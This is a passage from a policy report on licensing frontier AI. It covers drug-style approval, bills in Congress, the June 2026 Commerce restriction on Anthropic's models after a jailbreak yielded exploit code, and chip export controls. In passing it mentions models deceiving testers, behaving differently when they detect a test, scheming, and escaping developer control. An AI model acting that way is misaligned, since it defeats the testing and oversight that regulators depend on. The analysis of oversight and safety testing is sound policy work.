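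American law already has default rules for suspending and revoking licenses. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It can skip these steps if the violation was willful or if public health or safety requires it. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a certificate with immediate effect in an emergency. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that has 60 days to decide, and then to a federal court.

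Renting the 100,000 chips costs about $4.3 million a day, so leaving them idle during a 60-day appeal could cost the developer up to $260 million. The loss would be smaller if the developer used the chips for something else. If it won the appeal, it could resume training from the last checkpoint.

The effect of revoking a license depends on how the developer has released the model. The developer can switch the model off within minutes if customers reach it through the developer's own servers, but revocation does nothing to copies of weights that have been published. Because permission to publish weights is irreversible in practice, a regulator has good reason to demand more evidence before granting it.

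### ControlAI's stricter version

ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would require more licenses at lower thresholds. The group's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent agency run by commissioners from both parties, much like the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency would have a security board that could order dangerous models shut down.

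The agency would issue three types of license. A developer would need a training license for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and would have to file plans for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down. A cloud provider or data center operating above $10^{17}$ FLOP/s would need a compute license, which would require it to track its hardware and verify its customers. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application license stating the product's purpose and sector. The agency would automatically approve an application that was substantially similar to an existing license and involved no significant gain in capability.

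The second threshold looks much too low. About 100 H100 chips reach $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the capacity at which the 2023 executive order required companies to report. At 40 percent of that peak, they would need almost eight years to reach ControlAI's own threshold for a training license. The agency would therefore have to license many data centers that could not realistically train a covered model unless their owners linked them together.

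The application license would create even more work, because thousands of companies build products on the same few models. Automatic approval would cover most of these products, but someone would still have to decide what counts as substantially similar. ControlAI includes this tier because a developer could otherwise get a general-purpose model approved for one harmless use and then sell it for others.

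ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, even in models below the thresholds. One rule would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Taken literally, it would prohibit distillation and the use of AI coding tools in AI research. A statute aimed at the runaway self-improvement that worries ControlAI would need a much narrower rule.

### Deadlines, defaults and the burden of proof

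Two licensing laws with identical stages can differ greatly in strictness, depending on what happens when the regulator is slow or unsure. Drug regulation has handled this in several ways. *Certified Safe* recounts the history from 1937, when a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale.

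Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe. She repeatedly found the company's data incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. During the delay, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to give the agency 180 days and to require its explicit approval.

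Kelsey's case is a strong argument against default approval, since the outcome depended on one stubborn official. Default approval is most dangerous where an agency is understaffed, as a new AI office probably would be. But under default refusal, an agency that never has to answer can block a company without giving a reason that a court could review. The usual compromise is to require approval but set a deadline, after which the applicant can ask a court to order a decision.

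Deadlines can also make decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the effect is real, it is probably because reviewers who run out of time approve drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by allowing itself one extension, with written reasons, when a test gives an unexpected result.

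Time matters more in AI than in most licensed industries. If training compute doubles every six months, a developer that waits 180 days for approval starts training when unregulated rivals, perhaps abroad, are using twice as much compute. For the 100,000-chip cluster, the same wait would cost up to $780 million in rent. These losses favor a short deadline for deciding on the training license and a longer one for deciding on release, when officials have more to examine.

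Drug law makes a similar distinction. Before testing a drug on people, a company sends the FDA its plan, and it can start after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. It must wait for approval before selling the drug. A training license could work like the first step, with permission by default and a regulator able to stop the run. The comparison is imperfect because an early drug trial puts a few dozen volunteers at risk, while a stolen or escaped model could harm people who never agreed to take part.

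The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. Let $p$ be the probability that a model would cause a disaster, $H$ the harm if it does, and $B$ the benefit of releasing it if it doesn't. Release is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

$$(1-p)B > pH, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the model should be released only when the probability of harm, $p$, is below 1 percent. Suppose experts' estimates of $p$ range from 0.1 to 10 percent. A developer required to prove the model safe would fail because it can't rule out 10 percent, and a government required to prove it dangerous would fail because it can't rule out 0.1 percent. When the evidence is this poor, the burden of proof effectively decides whether the model is released.

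*Certified Safe* and ControlAI both put the burden of proof on the developer. ControlAI wants a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. (Because of a stray negative, its document literally says that developers may proceed only if a robust safety case *cannot* be made.) The argument for this approach is that the developer knows far more about its model than any official. The objection is that a company can't prove the absence of every danger, so a cautious agency could refuse any application.

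ControlAI suggests funding the reviews with fees from the regulated companies, as the FDA does. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug. If an AI office needed $100 million a year and reviewed 50 training runs in that time, it would have to charge $2 million for each, or 1.6 percent of the compute cost of a $10^{26}$ run. Frontier developers could easily afford that, but a university might not.

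The greater risk is that an office that depends on fees will start treating the companies as its customers. Congress could limit this by having the companies pay into the Treasury and setting the office's budget separately, but that would leave the office exposed to spending cuts.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), calls it the world's most powerful regulatory agency, and *Certified Safe* repeats this description. The FDA's power comes largely from approval, because a company that has spent years on a drug can't earn anything from it until the agency allows its sale. The same pressure would give an AI regulator access to information that developers now share only voluntarily. *Certified Safe* describes this access as a major advantage, along with the small number of models to review and the standard steps companies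 follow to develop them.

Both of these claims date from 2024 and have since become less secure. The number of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP may pass 200 by 2030. Developers also now do much more of their training after pretraining, so a model might change a good deal in the months after a regulator approves it.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. A drug is a defined substance, whereas it is hard to say where an AI product begins and ends. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms, those harms may spread from one system or person to others, and several companies may each do part of the development. They think better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could make approval more workable later.

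Drugs are also easier to recall than published AI models. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons of the medicine that remained. A published model can be copied endlessly, so no agency could recover every copy. This makes mistakes in approving AI more harmful, which strengthens the case for checking beforehand but weakens the claim that drug approval shows how to do it.

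The lack of agreed safety tests is a harder problem. In 1937 a laboratory at the American Medical Association identified the poison as soon as someone looked for it. The manufacturer had not run a test that already existed. An AI developer may run every available test and still not know whether its model is safe.

Some of the difficulty is statistical. If testers make $n$ independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 failed attempts. If users then make a million attempts, a rate just under that limit would still produce about 100 successes on average. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, which it won't if attackers find a new method or the model behaves differently when it detects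 a test.

*Certified Safe* takes this objection seriously. Two of the five challenges it lists are writing a specific and complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each one. It recommends urgent work on evaluations, release conditions and compute tracking so that approval can work in the future. The author plainly did not think a regulator could start certifying models in 2024.

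Supporters of early licensing can reasonably cite the history of drug approval. Congress required it in 1938, ten years before British researchers published the streptomycin trial that became a model for modern randomized trials. The FDA accepted crude evidence at first and raised its standards as the science improved, and companies paid for better studies because they couldn't sell new drugs without them. A licensing office could give AI companies the same incentive.

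The reply works better for the training license than for release. Even without a theory of when a model is safe, an inspector can check today whether a developer encrypts its weights, limits access to them, runs the promised tests and can shut down the cluster. A license with only these conditions would stop careless developers, but it would still let careful ones train a dangerous model. To prevent that, an official would need to know what the model will be able to do before the developer trains it, and no test shows that.

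### What the bills in Congress would do

Of the three main bills introduced in the 2025–2026 Congress, only one would license training.

| Bill | Permission to train | Condition for release | Who decides | Standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, after an initial pause | Federal approval | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Rules the department would write, plus a ban on superintelligence and its "precursors" | Up to 20 years in prison; 10-year industry bans; loss of authorization and assets |
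| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No | Taking part in federal tests | Department of Energy | No pass mark | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Disclosure of risks, without approval | Private verifiers licensed by the government | "Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the June draft |

#### A pause, then a license

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill covers systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold that the secretary of a new department would adjust every year.

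Accounts of the approval process differ slightly. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says that companies would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that they would need authorization to develop a covered model at all. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes a permit to work on advanced AI, which a laboratory would receive in return for giving the secretary complete access to its digital systems and data centers. On the last two accounts, the bill would require a license for training itself.

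First, however, there would be a pause until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. The Standard mentions no automatic end date. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund them. Taken literally, the ban on fine-tuning would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

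The permanent ban would be harder to apply than the license, because the department would have to judge from a training plan whether the finished model would count as superintelligence. An early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release from the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower definition, AI that exceeds humans "across most domains". Both definitions also include systems able to disempower humanity.

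The threshold for precursor traits is lower. Roll Call lists a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. California already requires developers to report some kinds of deception by their models, so legislators there expect it to happen. If one proven lie to a tester counted as a precursor trait, the department might have to ban otherwise ordinary models.

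The department could order a company to take a dangerous system off the internet, change it or disable it. Companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls a "corporate death penalty", and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare these prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The threat of prison is a far stronger deterrent than the fines in the state laws, but prosecutors would still have to prove that someone recklessly broke a standard that may be vague.

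#### Testing without a pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, introduced a milder bill in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would apply to AI systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a partly classified program to test for dangers such as loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and scheming by the model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

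Under the bill, a developer could not deploy a covered model without taking part and giving the department the information it asked for. But the bill sets no result that a model must achieve, so a developer that had cooperated could still release a model that did badly. This avoids the problem of having no agreed test, but it leaves the government with evidence of a danger and no power under the bill to act on it.

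The sponsors intended the program to prepare for stronger oversight. The bill's text on Congress.wiki gives the Secretary of Energy 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, based on the test results. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Testing first makes sense if the main obstacle to licensing is ignorance, though a year is a short time to create a new science of testing.

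#### Licensing the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, also uses licenses, but for the organizations that check developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. Frontier developers would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, but they would not need approval to train or release a model.

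The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes such as a cyberattack. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would oversee the system with $300 million over three years.

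Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. The government would revoke a verifier's license if its work proved unreliable. Competition might equally lower standards, because developers choose and pay the organizations that judge them. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Revocation is supposed to keep verifiers strict, but the government may learn that one was too lenient only after a catastrophe.

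Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This implies that the version introduced in July lets the government halt a model only in an emergency. That power is much narrower than a license, because the developer could continue until officials noticed the danger and proved that it was close.

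The June package would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A state could then hardly introduce its own training license, and the package would not have created a federal one.

#### Prospects in the next Congress

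In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. All three bills expire if they are not law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress will be more favorable to strict regulation. When Sanders and Casar published their bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass under Republican control. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants the bill at the top of the party's agenda. Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not agree. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 1 that it was still unclear how the party would approach AI, and that some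 incoming committee leaders opposed a special AI panel because it would reduce their authority.

President Trump would also have to sign any bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats.

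## Approval without a statute: United States, 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which included a clause disclaiming mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. By the end of the month OpenAI was also holding back a model at the White House's request. In both cases officials controlled the release of finished models but did not restrict training. Congress had passed no law giving anyone the power to approve AI models.

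### The voluntary framework

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government.

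The White House nearly issued the order in May but pulled it over fears that it would hold back innovation, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The final version cut the review window from 90 days to 30. That window ends at the release to partners, so the public may wait longer.

The clause on licensing limits only the section it appears in. It provides that nothing in "this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, so an agency can't use that section as its legal basis for a license. But agencies keep their powers under other laws, which a later section of the order expressly preserves. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. Commerce's next action was hard to reconcile with the policy, but it didn't violate the text.

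### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix security flaws.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He demanded that the company obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

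The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models given the exploit task could all do it, including the company's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

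David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a very different account. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that internal tools and automated agents could route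 a foreign employee's work to a restricted model without anyone choosing it. A chip exporter has to check only one buyer per shipment, whereas Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. For a service of that size, a nationality rule amounts to a complete shutdown unless the provider has already verified every user's nationality.

The government began easing the controls on June 26, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American organizations and agencies. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Limits on Mythos 5 for organizations outside the United States remained.

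By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and a large allocation of computing power for government testing and research. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

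### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was due for release while Anthropic's models were still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied the next day.

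Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model, which would mean officials were granting permission customer by customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which suggests something closer to notification.

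On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman told CNBC he had had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But in June, OpenAI had said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

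The administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June order in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that several senators wrote to ask what the framework contained. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, but nobody outside the government can check whether officials treat similar models alike.

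### How export law reached a model on American servers

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. It usually does this by publishing rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

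The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats it as an export to the employee's home country. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or green-card holders.

It is much harder to say what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would have affected almost no one except Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

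Commerce could also argue that some of the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all the others, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate them from the controlled ones, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

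The broadest theory is that using the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. A user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights or code.

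Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to the model could distill it. The article counters that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the runnable version of ordinary software, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Legislators sometimes pass laws just to clarify existing ones, so the bill isn't conclusive, but it doesn't help Commerce's case.

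The regulation Lutnick cited is another weak point because it deals with military intelligence in a specific group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while his letter also covered people from other countries, such as Canada, and people with no connection to intelligence work. He also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies. Four members of the House asked him whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for using that power. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

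Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the models and their outputs are informational materials. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government a good argument that the court had nothing left to decide. Whether Commerce can impose such controls again may stay unresolved until it tries.

### Other powers already on the books

Export law isn't the only existing power that officials could try. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while President Biden's AI order was still in force, asks whether the government could track and license hardware, training and release without new legislation. Its short answer is no, but it finds several powers that would do part of the job:

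| Power | Possible use | Reach over training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | Demand reports on training runs and safety tests | Tracking only | Past surveys were one-off, not continuous |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Give chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions | Yes | Unused since the Cold War |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Make dealings with foreigners depend on safety tests | Foreign customers renting American computing power | Exempts "informational materials" |
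| Conditions on federal contracts | Require safe practices in training and a review before publication | Yes, for contractors | A company can give up the contracts |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unsafe models as an unfair practice, then settle for audits or deletion | Case by case | Written for consumer protection, not national security |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize data centers in a national emergency | Yes, by shutting the machines down | Never used; may not cover computers |

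The allocation power in the Defense Production Act comes closest to a training license. The government could reserve chips for companies that met its conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work. But Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to increase industrial output, and the Trump and Biden administrations used it in the pandemic to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccines. According to the memorandum, the Act is unlikely to be used to hold back AI. The powers also lapse unless Congress keeps renewing the Act, which was then due to expire in September 2025.

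The same Act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Developers could use it to agree on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. The memorandum calls this a possible "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime". Unlike the 2026 arrangements, it would apply to training, but it would not bind a developer that refused to sign.

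### What a statute would have changed

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) reproduces the 12 questions that four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick on June 18. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic had to do to regain access, how long a decision would take and who would make it. A licensing statute would normally settle the last three points before any company applied.

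A statute would also normally give the company a way to appeal. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's default rules on notice and judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials exceeded their statutory authority, but those cases are slow and hard to win.

Anthropic got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks by negotiating with the department that had shut it down, and it promised things, such as computing power for government research, that had little to do with the flaw. On appeal, a review board would have had to decide only whether the fix worked. That might not have been any faster, since an airline that appeals an emergency revocation may wait 60 days for an answer.

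A statute could also provide milder remedies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has only blunt tools, such as emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. The eventual technical fix was a better filter. If an official could have ordered one within a week and suspended only security-related requests in the meantime, most users would have noticed little. According to Sacks, Anthropic had already refused to act, which is a reason to make such an order enforceable.

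Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic later circulated a draft bill setting out such a process. Under the bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The judge would need to find an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

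This test would be very hard to meet. On Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, Commerce would have had no case. Even on Sacks's account, it would have needed to show that a catastrophic attack was close. A company that the law would regulate has good reason to want such a strict test. The draft would also prohibit every other agency from suspending a model, including through export controls. It is less clear whether the draft would stop officials from making informal requests, as they did with OpenAI.

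### Was it licensing?

From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic needed a license to let foreigners use its models, on pain of criminal penalties. In practice, it couldn't serve Americans without one either. The requirement applied to Anthropic alone and came after the company had released its product.

The dispute is mainly over what this means for other developers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded within days that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the same case at greater length. It argues that OpenAI agreed to wait because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It worries that a president could secretly use that power, for example,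 to give one party's national committee early access to a model but not the other's.

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for this view. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that any firm ignoring the order's pathway should by now be aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models. Officials say they also asked Anthropic to hold back before they sent the letter. A company that has seen a rival refuse a request and lose its main product can't treat the next request as purely voluntary.

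The government's defense is that it acted in response to a specific danger. Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Sacks presented the controls as a last resort. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The controls also ended once Anthropic had a better filter, as one would expect of an emergency measure.

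This defense would be stronger if Commerce had treated similar models alike. Rozenshtein reports that the department had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, as Anthropic says, then shutting down Fable 5 protected nobody. Commerce may have had more alarming evidence than the public has seen, or another motive, such as the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Anthropic also warned that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

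The argument that companies cooperated voluntarily rests mainly on OpenAI. It received no legal order, and both it and Anthropic had already agreed to give the government's testers early access to major models. On July 9 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the executive order as stopping short of formal licensing and warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. But letting officials test a model is different from waiting for their consent to sell it. OpenAI said it had planned an open launch and disliked the process, but it accepted the delay as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a longer delay if it refused.

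OpenAI's release therefore looks like de facto licensing, though one case doesn't prove that every later release needs approval. The administration's supporters were divided about it. After the request to OpenAI, Sacks warned that the country would deviate from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

None of this gave officials a say over training. Anthropic could have started a larger training run on the day it received the letter, although its foreign employees could not have used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to help. The voluntary framework lets a developer consult the government while a model is under development, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before training further. An "is informed" letter might apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if foreign staff have access to it, but it would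 not stop a company from training a model with American staff on chips it already owns.

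## Licenses for chips and rented computing power

The US government already licenses the machines developers use to train models, but only when the machines go abroad or serve certain foreign companies. No other licensing of computing power is comparable in scale. Nvidia can sell 100,000 chips to a data center in Texas without a license, but sending its better chips to Beijing requires an export license from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the June letter to Anthropic.

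### Which chips need a license, and how a company gets one

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} = \frac{\text{operations per second}}{10^{12}} \times \text{bits}$$

An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same TPP.

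A data-center chip needs a license for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips also need one because they have a high performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area. The density test stops manufacturers from getting around the TPP limit by selling many small chips instead of a few large ones. BIS introduced it in October 2023, a year after its first controls on AI chips, to replace a test of how fast chips exchange data. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the same revision extended the license requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries.

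These are the approximate scores of some well-known chips, calculated from their published speeds:

| Chip | TPP | Position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | License required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Not allowed |

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within U.S. export limits. The Trump administration required a license for it anyway in April 2025, then promised in July to grant the licenses (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, Bloomberg). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H20 had been "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. An official who licenses training runs for safety reasons could face similar pressure to use licenses as leverage in trade talks.

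The exporter applies to BIS, naming the product, quantity, buyer, final user and intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and can then go to the president. BIS may approve the application, with or without conditions, refuse it, or return it without a decision.

Federal regulations give the government 90 days to decide on a license application or send it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant. The H200 licenses took much longer, in a process that "spanned more than half a year", according to an Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

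Whether an exporter gets a license depends heavily on the default that BIS sets for that kind of export. A presumption of approval means officials need a reason to refuse. An exporter facing a presumption of denial needs an unusually good case. Case-by-case review has no default, so the outcome is hard to predict.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the most complete design for licensing AI chips on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country in the world, and then relaxed the requirement according to where the buyer and its parent company had their headquarters. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) sets out three tiers:

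| Tier | Countries | Chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | Allowed up to a quota | Presumption of denial, but Tier 1 companies could store their own weights in secure facilities |
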